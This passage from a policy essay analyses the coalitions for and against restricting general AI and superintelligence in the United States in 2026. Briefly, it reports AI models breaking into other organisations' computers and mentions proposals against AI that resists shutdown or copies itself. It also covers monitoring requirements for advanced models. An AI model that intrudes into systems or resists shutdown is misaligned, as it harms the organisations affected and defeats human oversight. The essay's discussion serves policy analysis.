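One principle repeats the Statement's conditional ban on superintelligence. Another would forbid designs that let AI systems copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Developers of highly autonomous systems would need an independent review before starting work, unless people could obviously control the result. Most of the other principles concern present harms. Companies would have to label AI-generated content and test chatbots for their effects on suicidal users. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic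 harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

None of the principles limits how general a system may be. The preamble favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", a phrase close to Aguirre's "Tool AI", but a general assistant that reliably obeyed its users could qualify as such a tool.

So far 908 people and 313 organisations have signed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to the version ratified in New Orleans, they agree only with "the spirit" of its 33 principles, so signing does not commit anyone to all of them. That may be how it attracted Mustafa Suleyman, who in November 2025 announced a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

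The ban on superintelligence is less popular than some other parts of the declaration. In the institute's poll, 69% of likely voters supported it, while Hardin reports that 83% agreed humanity must remain in control of AI and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. The institute has budgeted up to $8 million for advertisements in five states, under the slogan "Protect What's Human".

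On 15 September 2026 nearly 300 people attended the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders said he would introduce a permanent ban on superintelligence and that he hoped Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon spoke next, saying "We're not doomers" before he called for removing all Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories and curbing any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China. The two men showed little sign of agreeing on how to regulate AI, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

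The alliance's positions on export controls and treaties conflict less than they seem to. America restricted exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it, and Sanders and Casar list export controls among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad. But each country would need a way to check that the other was obeying a treaty, and inspections will be harder to arrange if one government is expelling the other's scientists.

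Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, raised a different suspicion at the Assembly. Some AI executives had just called for slower development, and Roy wondered aloud whether they wanted to "corner the market", according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*. Stigler would have shared that suspicion, and it could lead Roy to oppose the charters in Sanders and Casar's bill. Roy also said that some of his free-enterprise Republican friends had scolded him for raising questions about AI at all.

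### Who has endorsed the bill

Signing a declaration is easier than supporting a bill with definitions, a pause and prison sentences. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. A pause is a large part of what Sanders and Casar want, although it can be temporary.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill itself. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", as the Los Angeles Times reported. If they own shares in their employers, as many AI staff do, they are campaigning against their own financial interest. Olson's main theory does not explain such people well,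 and his footnote about movements whose members expect an enormous benefit fits them better.

Some people who work on AI safety full-time have been more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the sponsors deserved credit, but he did not endorse the ban and wanted "a more measured approach," according to Roll Call. Separately, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, urged Trump and Xi to focus on AI safety and called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

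The day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She sits on two House subcommittees that deal with technology and energy, but leads neither. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports a reply from a man who said he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. The situation he described closely matches that of the patient in Jones's example, who should accept a gamble that healthy people should refuse.

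Another of Sanders' proposals could weaken support for the ban. Tom's Hardware also reports that earlier in 2026 he introduced a bill to put half of the country's AI companies into public ownership and pay every American a $1,000 dividend. If it passed, every voter would have a small stake in the companies that a ban would hurt.

### What each ally stands to gain

Unions have the clearest financial interest in restriction, because general AI could replace their members. The American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, both signed the declaration. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, supports the declaration's "spirit" and attached its own statement with eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, better training and a voice for workers in AI research. None of the eight mentions superintelligence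 or distinguishes general AI from narrow AI. The federation wants AI that does not displace workers, and narrow programs can displace them too. Unions might support a narrow-only policy, but they have not endorsed one.

Churches have little money at stake. They can contribute congregations, buildings and respectability, as they did in the campaigns against human cloning. According to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), the Vatican hosted a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026 that ended with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, and the organisers presented it as an outgrowth of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim of America's National Association of Evangelicals signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, one principle of which is that AI should not supplant family, friendship or faith communities. Some clergy may also fear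 that people will take their troubles to a chatbot instead of a priest, though that is conjecture. A policy allowing only narrow AI would offer only partial protection, because a company could still train a small chatbot solely for companionship.

Child-safety campaigners are also possible, but not certain, supporters of a narrow-only policy. Parents whose children died by suicide after talking to chatbots came to the Assembly, and the group Parents RISE! signed the declaration. Their interest is concentrated because the harm fell on a few identifiable families. They want tests before release, legal liability and an end to designs that make children emotionally dependent, and Congress could grant all of that without restricting general AI.

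Safety organisations come closest to endorsing a restriction on general AI, and Aguirre himself proposed the nearest version. But Steinhauser's group prefers something milder than Sanders and Casar's bill, and Public First campaigns for openness and against preemption. These organisations need donors more than they need any particular law, so they have a reason to avoid positions that would drive large donors away.

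Many critics of AI companies do not expect superintelligence. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, calls them skeptics and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity. Skeptics worry more about fraud, bias and corporate power. Some people go further and dismiss talk of an AI apocalypse as more hype for the industry, as Axios noted when Sanders announced his ban. Tran argues that disputes between skeptics and people who fear catastrophe have often stalled regulation, but that the two groups can work together. Her example is California's SB 53, which was milder than its predecessor, SB 1047, and combined a response to catastrophic risk with protection for whistleblowers and a fund for public computing.

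She also cites the United Packinghouse Workers of America, which united black and white workers in the 1940s even though employers had exploited the divisions between them. Both groups wanted better pay and conditions from the same companies, and a pay rise for one could be a rise for both. The members of the AI alliance also have a common opponent, but they want different things from it, so a company could settle with the parents and keep fighting the unions.

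Lawyers, accountants and sellers of specialised software could also gain from limits on general AI. Under two of the declaration's principles, AI systems would have to make clear that they are not professionals, and any system doing the work of a lawyer, doctor or therapist would have to meet the same duties to clients as a human professional. Both requirements would make it more expensive to replace a professional. But the institute named no bar association, medical association or software company among the main supporters in its announcement. Professional bodies might prefer licensing rules that keep out narrow and general AI alike, and the partners of a law firm may welcome software that does their junior lawyers' work. Whether any of these groups would support a narrow-only policy is conjecture.

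Support from companies that make narrow AI is uncertain, although in theory they are ideal "bootleggers", supporters who would profit from the restriction. Many companies that sell AI for one purpose, such as drafting contracts, rent a general model from OpenAI or Anthropic and build their product on top of it. A ban would put them out of business unless they could train a replacement. Alphabet makes AlphaFold, a narrow model, but it also makes general models that earn far more. The companies that would clearly gain train narrow models from scratch and sell nothing else, and most of them are small.

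### The November votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres won the alliance's most impressive victories, though few of them were voting on general AI. On 3 November 2026 people in ten states voted on local measures about data centres. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported the next morning that 33 of 45 restrictive measures had passed. Of the other 12, six looked likely to pass, and five places had not yet reported. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after the counting, found 41 measures in all and reported that restriction won on 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

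The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) has a misleading headline. It reports that at least six places voted for an outright ban, including the Ohio towns of Urbana and Hubbard, where about three-quarters of voters were in favour. Many of the other measures cap a project's electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 American homes use. Some halt approvals for a limited period, such as 180 days. A measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

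These rules concern power, water, land and local consent, so they restrict very different things from a narrow-only policy. A 25-megawatt cap would stop a large data center whether it streamed films or trained only protein models. A narrow-only policy would allow both and restrict general models wherever companies trained them.

The campaigners' accounts fit that reading. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Memphis, black-led groups had earlier fought pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Such groups want clean air and a say in what gets built near them, which politicians can offer without restricting AI. In September the House of Representatives prepared to vote on a bill to shield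 households from higher electricity costs, and the White House has asked technology companies to sign a pledge with the same purpose.

Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The true ratio may have been much lower, but the companies still lost almost everywhere despite spending more. A small town is closer to Olson's intermediate group than to his latent one, because each household has a good deal to lose, neighbours notice who turns up to meetings, and a few hundred votes can decide the result. A national campaign against general AI would have none of these advantages, but it could recruit people who have already learned to organise.

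Some businesses will profit from the new limits. The National Law Review's analysis tells investors that existing data centres may command higher rents because the measures make it harder for competitors to build. An AI company that already owns plenty of computing power could therefore gain an advantage over a newcomer that doesn't.

### Leicht's criticism of the alliance

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the alliance is good at defeating laws but bad at passing them. His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In *The Flood*, he writes that the draft would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI (the most capable systems) into a federal law that is easier to enforce. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal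 body that tests such systems. In return, companies would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

Prominent safety groups rejected the draft outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, paid for advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says that the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

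Leicht traces this reaction to the 2025 fight over the ban on state AI laws. Child-safety groups, unions and populists all wanted to stop the ban, so they could work together without agreeing on anything else. Most of them would never give up state laws in exchange for tighter control of frontier systems, because those laws deal with the harms they care about. A safety group that accepted the exchange would lose its allies.

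The same problem would be worse for a narrow-only policy, because its supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans. Suppose Republican senators offered to cap general AI if Congress also overrode every state law on chatbots and workplace software. Somebody who thinks general AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone should accept, but a group of bereaved parents or a union would have good reason to refuse.

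Leicht concedes that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that a senator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or privacy may look at what happened to Trahan and decide to say nothing about AI.

Leicht expects new money to further concentrate AI safety funding in a few organisations. AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, which will make many of their employees rich, and some will want to spend money on AI policy. Their opinions vary widely: some want the most capable systems kept inside the laboratories, some want gradual public release, and others want the government to nationalise the companies. But only a few safety organisations have experienced political staff, so most of the money would go to them and to the strategy they have already chosen. Opponents could then attack all AI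 safety spending as the work of one small network. Leicht would prefer many separate groups, some conservative and some progressive, including groups that call for a pause if donors want them.

The employees' money has a further drawback for a narrow-only policy. A donor who still holds $5 million of shares in a company that sells general AI could lose most of it under a strict ban, so she has a reason to prefer safety standards. Cerón Uribe and Scholz show that some employees will back a ban anyway, but an organisation that wants donations from hundreds of their colleagues may avoid discussing one.

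Leicht's remedy also has drawbacks. If five safety groups offered Congress five different bargains, legislators could choose the weakest and still claim that safety advocates supported it. Leicht accepts that the groups would quarrel, but thinks competition would improve their proposals.

### Does waiting improve the terms?

The safety groups reply, in an argument Leicht sets out fairly, that their bargaining position will improve with time. As states pass more laws and voters pay more attention to AI, companies should have to offer more in return for preemption. The groups also think Democrats will lead on regulating technology and cannot win a majority without unions and child-safety groups.

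Events since the draft have helped the case for waiting. Democrats won both chambers, and by September Trahan and Obernolte had introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have independent evaluators assess the most capable systems. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends partly on what companies would get in exchange for accepting the evaluators. Preemption would also weaken the alliance in later negotiations, because states could no longer pass the stricter laws that give companies a reason to bargain.

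Waiting is riskier if the danger is close. Suppose a deal today would cut the total risk of catastrophe by 20%. If Congress waited two years instead, it would have a 50% chance of passing a law that halves the remaining risk and a 50% chance of passing nothing. If hardly any of the danger falls within those two years, waiting cuts the total risk by 25% on average and is the better choice. If a third of the danger falls within them, waiting cuts it by only about 17%, which is less than the deal would. So people who expect superintelligence soon should be the most willing to compromise, while a union that mainly wants to keep state labour laws can hold out.

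### If narrow AI also replaced jobs

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told AFP that superintelligence could by definition "replace every human job". That argument is effective for recruiting unions, but narrow tools could also replace many jobs. Suppose general AI would eliminate 30% of the jobs in an industry and narrow tools alone would eliminate 10%. A policy allowing only narrow tools would save 20% of the jobs, so the industry's union should want it. If narrow tools alone would eliminate 25%, the policy would save only 5%, and the union would do better to campaign for redundancy pay or limits on all automation.

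No group has said what it would do in that case, so the last column below is conjecture.

| Member | Position so far | Likely response if narrow AI replaced many jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Several signed the declaration; none of those named here has endorsed a narrow-only policy | Leave, or demand limits on narrow AI as well |
| Churches | Several church groups signed the declaration | Mostly stay, though some would object to the unemployment |
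| Child-safety groups | Some signed the declaration | Little change, since jobs are not their concern |
| Opponents of data centres | Won local limits on construction | Little change, unless narrow AI also needed large data centres |
| Safety organisations | Divided between a ban and milder rules | Stay, but with fewer allies |
| Threatened professions and firms | Mostly uncommitted | Turn to licensing rules that cover all AI |
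| Makers of narrow AI | Uncommitted | Defend the policy, against the unions |

The alliance therefore has a central conflict. Better narrow tools would make a ban on general AI less harmful to patients and consumers, but also less effective at protecting wages. Unions could ask for limits on the tools too, although Becker's theory predicts that those limits would create new opponents.

A tax might hold the alliance together better than a wider ban. Tran notes that Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" to pass some of the gains from automation to the workers it displaces. If the tax also applied to narrow AI, unions would gain something from a narrow-only policy even if the policy saved few jobs. The tax would fall on the makers of narrow AI, the only members of the possible alliance whose profits would rise automatically with a ban on general AI.

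## The alliance against restriction, and the AI companies that ask for limits

The opponents of restriction have an easier task than the alliance that wants it, because they only need to agree that Congress should not act. They include venture capitalists, companies that sell chips and computing power, developers who publish their models for anyone to use, and the president. The companies closest to building superintelligence are harder to classify as supporters or opponents, because several of them asked in 2026 for limits on how fast they develop AI, even though they have so much to lose.

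### Investors, suppliers and the president

In September, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan round-up of reactions. But he accepts some oversight. In June he signed an order that provides for federal officials to review powerful models before release, though its stated goals were to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). A leaked draft gave officials 90 days for the review. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised him on AI, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026). The final version gave officials 30 days, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported. Olson expected industries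 to do best in negotiations like this one, over details such as the length of a review that few voters will ever hear about.

Venture capitalists also make a moral case. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main donors, argued that slowing AI will cause deaths and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, so delaying a complete cure by a year could lead to that many deaths. But the same delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.18 percentage points (600,000 divided by the US population of 340 million). Andreessen's argument therefore works only for people who think the danger is smaller than that or that a delay would not reduce it.

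Start-up founders worry more about power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written pages about aligning AI (making it do what people intend) but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules for the leading laboratories to protect them from competition, because they can afford many lawyers and would help write the rules.

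His first objection applies to a narrow-only policy too. Somebody would have to decide whether a program that reads papers, designs drugs and orders chemicals is still narrow, and a wrong decision could ruin its maker. His second objection applies to licences more than to a ban.

Developers of open models have a practical reason to resist restrictions. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run or change it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a regulator with the power to withdraw dangerous models would probably stop developers from publishing capable ones. Meta has published many models this way. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel, Freedom Bunker reports.

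AI companies that agree to release models later could be treated as a cartel, even if their motives are sincere, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Amodei has asked the government for a waiver, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Companies that supply computing power are less united. In June 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang accused Amodei of thinking AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so it benefits when there are many of them. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Amodei's proposal for independent auditors. But he wanted both open and closed models to thrive, and said a handful of entities must not control AI.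 Microsoft can rent data centres to the makers of either kind of model.

Businesses that use general AI have a simpler interest in keeping it cheap. Many American companies now depend on Chinese open models that cost as little as a thirtieth as much to run, according to Freedom Bunker. A firm that uses one of these models to answer customers' emails would hardly notice a six-month delay to the next OpenAI release, but a strict rule allowing only narrow AI could force it to hire people. So such firms are easier to recruit against a ban on today's systems than against a cap on future ones.

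### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to keep internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord came after AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the executives said they were promising to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware.

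The accord addresses several of the opponents' complaints. It creates no regulator who could abuse a kill switch, imposes no licence fee on start-ups and delays no medicine. Senators who would rather not vote on a ban can also cite the accord instead, which makes it attractive to the vote-seeking politicians Peltzman describes.

The accord is weak when a promise becomes expensive to keep. If an auditor warned one of the six companies that its new model was unsafe and would take three months to fix, the company could lose billions of dollars by waiting but would face only embarrassment for going ahead. Sanders and Casar already accuse AI companies of ignoring earlier promises to pause. Amodei, whose company signed the accord, wrote two months later that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

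The accord also concerns how companies manage their work rather than what they may build, so a company could keep every promise in it and still develop superintelligence.

### Patients as a political force

A man told Representative Ansari that he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider a ban on superintelligence. Any politician would find him hard to answer, because they could not accuse a dying man of greed as they could an AI company.

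Organised patients have put far more pressure on drug regulators than one reply on social media puts on Congress. In October 1988 AIDS activists from the group ACT UP besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines in the United States, to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the FDA formally adopted accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease be sold on early evidence, such as a change in a blood test, that it will probably help.

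In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA tended to approve drugs sooner when the disease had a wealthy patient organisation or a lot of press coverage. This doesn't prove that the organisations sped up approval, because the diseases that attract money and reporters may also be the ones doctors consider most urgent. But individual cases also suggest that patient organisations influence approval. In 2021, for example, the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the Alzheimer's Association had campaigned for, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence unconvincing.

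Many of these organisations take money from industry. Matthew McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American ones in *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (2017) and found that at least 83% received funds from drug, medical device or biotechnology companies. Through such donations, a company with an interest in faster approval can help patients who sincerely want the same thing make their case, much as in Trumbull's "legitimacy coalitions".

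Patient groups would solve Olson's collective action problem for the opponents of restriction. They already have members, staff and allies in Congress, because people join them for advice and company as well as politics. Some also helped to resist an earlier attempt to ban a technology, the American bill that would have outlawed research on cloned embryos.

A ban on general AI would be harder to organise against than a slow drug regulator. AIDS activists could name the drugs they wanted, but nobody can name the medicines that a ban would prevent or the patients who would have taken them. A law that clearly exempted protein models and diagnostic tools would also satisfy some patients, as Britain's licences for embryo research did. The most determined opponents would probably be patients with diseases that nobody understands.

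Drug companies would matter as much as the patients. They would have little reason to finance a campaign against the law if their scientists found narrow tools nearly as useful as general models. Companies that had rebuilt their laboratories around general models would have a reason to finance one, and they would already have a network of sympathetic allies.

### What the AI companies asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324. Willison notes that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

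The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the American government to back international work on technology and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The technology might include ways to check how fast a rival is training its models. Mowshowitz supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and stresses that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI accepted in its own statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

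Fortune (2026) suggested that the cautious wording might reflect the companies' recent trouble with the government. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models because of officials' concerns. So the companies already knew that Washington could restrict general AI.

Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his proposal. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the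 rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with other countries.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access, adding that companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust waiver. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that development should slow. Zuckerberg was the most prominent AI executive to object.

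On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the law he wants. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using an advanced model. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block a dangerous release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop more advanced ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

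The length of that wait makes a large difference. Suppose a company trains a better model every 120 days. Its researchers would have the newest model's help for 106 days with a 14-day wait, but for only 30 days with a 90-day wait, and would use the previous model the rest of the time. The longer wait would reduce how much each model helps build the next, but wouldn't stop it from helping. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, considers even 90 days too short, because AI progress could still accelerate dramatically.

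A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards. OpenAI suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Before going further, a company whose model reached a threshold would have to show that people could still monitor the model.

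OpenAI's idea is the closest of these to a narrow-only policy, because it would cap general ability directly. A cap based on predicting ordinary text would also leave AlphaFold alone, whereas a cap on computing power might restrict a much larger protein model. But Altman and Brockman would limit how far AI may surpass people, while a narrow-only policy would stop general AI before it surpassed them. Amodei rejects a ban, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first and partly because he thinks companies can make it safe.

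### Why would an AI company ask for limits?

These requests have at least four plausible explanations, which predict different conduct.

| Explanation | What companies should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Each wants the race to slow, but only if everyone slows | Keep racing while lobbying for a binding rule and a way to check that rivals obey |
| They want an advantage over rivals | Support rules that cost rivals more, and resist any rule that would end their own business |
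| They fear the harm | Accept large losses to reduce it, even if rivals do not follow |
| They want a good reputation | Make visible promises that cost little, and lobby quietly for something weaker |

**No AI company can leave the race by itself.** Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two AI companies will each earn $40 billion if they both race or both slow down, but the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both race and 5% if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns $10 billion, its rival earns $70 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 9%.

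Both companies would rather slow together than race together. But whatever its rival does, a company earns $30 billion more by racing and adds at most four percentage points to the danger, so it will race unless it would pay at least $7.5 billion to reduce the danger by one point. A law that slowed both companies would leave them better off than if both raced.

Much of what the companies have said fits this account. Amodei's proposed evaluators would let each company check on the others, and he wants Congress to bind them all. Barnett once took the absence of such lobbying as a sign that companies did not want collective restraint, but that evidence has weakened. Google's conduct also fits the account. Hassabis agreed in September that development should slow, yet Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model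 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind then credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement the day before Amodei's second essay appeared.

A company that asks for limits because it is trapped in a race should want the government to have more power to stop its rivals. Anthropic's lobbying fits this explanation badly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that the company has promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe.

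Bullock goes too far in concluding that everything in Anthropic's lobbying record is consistent with a company that wants to race with as little democratic oversight as possible. Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that required safety plans, gave $40 million to a group that opposes preemption, and opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Amodei called that ban "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. But the October draft contradicts Amodei's later statement that states should be free to go further than federal law.

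**An advantage over rivals.** Stigler would expect leading companies to welcome costly testing and fight a ban, and Amodei's position fits both expectations. Anthropic can pay for risk assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fear that the result could be regulatory capture, in which companies continue to act dangerously with official approval.

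Other details fit less well. Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare notes, and he opposes any law that would protect AI companies from being sued. Anthropic's own waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would burden the leader more than the companies behind it.

Critics disagree about what advantage he is seeking. Le Pogam thinks Anthropic wants to lock in its position at the top, while a user of X accused it of begging for a handbrake because it had fallen behind. Both could be partly true, since a large company that trails one rival still leads hundreds of others. But a motive that fits whether Anthropic is ahead or behind predicts very little.

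Musk may also have a commercial motive for his support. Anthropic buys data-centre capacity from him, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. But a slower Anthropic might need less of it, so his interests as a supplier and as a rival conflict.

The best evidence that the AI companies fear harm from AI is what they have given up without any assurance that rivals would follow. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models and moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to making them safer, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about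 half of it.

Outsiders cannot easily check that cost. In late October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, saying the delay was to protect its models' weights from theft. That makes it less likely that Amodei later invented a noble reason for a missed deadline. But a thief could sell the same model more cheaply, so a purely selfish company might also have waited. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

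The companies have also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two still more powerful models on 9 November. That month METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sacks argues that if Amodei really thinks AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

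Sacks's argument proves less than he supposes. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks it would be 12% if less careful companies took the lead, could sincerely fear AI and still build it. But that reasoning is very convenient for anyone who wants to build AI anyway. The employees who signed the July letter are easier to believe, because many own shares in companies that a slowdown could hurt, though signing committed them to little. Not all their colleagues agree with them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that some people at Anthropic have concluded that humans could safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, a view Amodei rejects.

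**Reputation.** Amodei openly describes how a good reputation helps Anthropic. He writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that recruits may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to fit in at Anthropic.

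If Amodei is right, concern for reputation can make companies safer whatever their motives, but only in ways that recruits and customers can see. This explanation predicts the gap between his essays and the October draft, since far more people read chief executives' essays than lobbyists' drafts. Reputation explains the expensive steps less well, because a company that wanted only good publicity could have announced the evaluators without moving its researchers.

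The timing is ambiguous. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, and Amodei asked for a legal speed limit 11 days later, when investors had already paid. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reported that OpenAI had passed up a share sale in 2026, and that Altman called such a sale "ill-advised" given "everything happening with safety". OpenAI may have been cautious about AI, or about selling shares soon after a scandal.

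No single motive explains all of this, and the executives probably do not share one. Fear best explains the unilateral delays, while commercial advantage best explains why the requests stop short of a ban. Under any of the four explanations, the companies that now ask for limits would probably resist a narrow-only policy, because none of their leaders has offered to give up general AI.

To learn more about Anthropic's motives, Bullock has proposed that somebody turn Amodei's essay into a strong federal bill and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities. If Anthropic spends heavily to pass a bill that lets the government block Anthropic's models, the theory that the company only wants an advantage will be much harder to defend.

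## Whether governments would restrict general AI if others did not

A law that let American officials block dangerous models would not stop a laboratory in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi from building one. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a global public good, so governments can free ride on one another much as citizens can. The temptation to free ride depends on how countries' efforts combine to produce that safety.

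### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways of combining efforts in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and Scott Barrett applied them to relations between countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

Some public goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. A stable climate, for example, depends on total emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. If a small country does nothing to cut its emissions, the result hardly changes.

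Other goods depend on the best single effort. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful mission to deflect it would save everybody, and a rich country might well pay for it alone. Research on controlling AI is partly like this, because any developer could use a reliable method once somebody published it. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety research can also make AI more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep it from their rivals.

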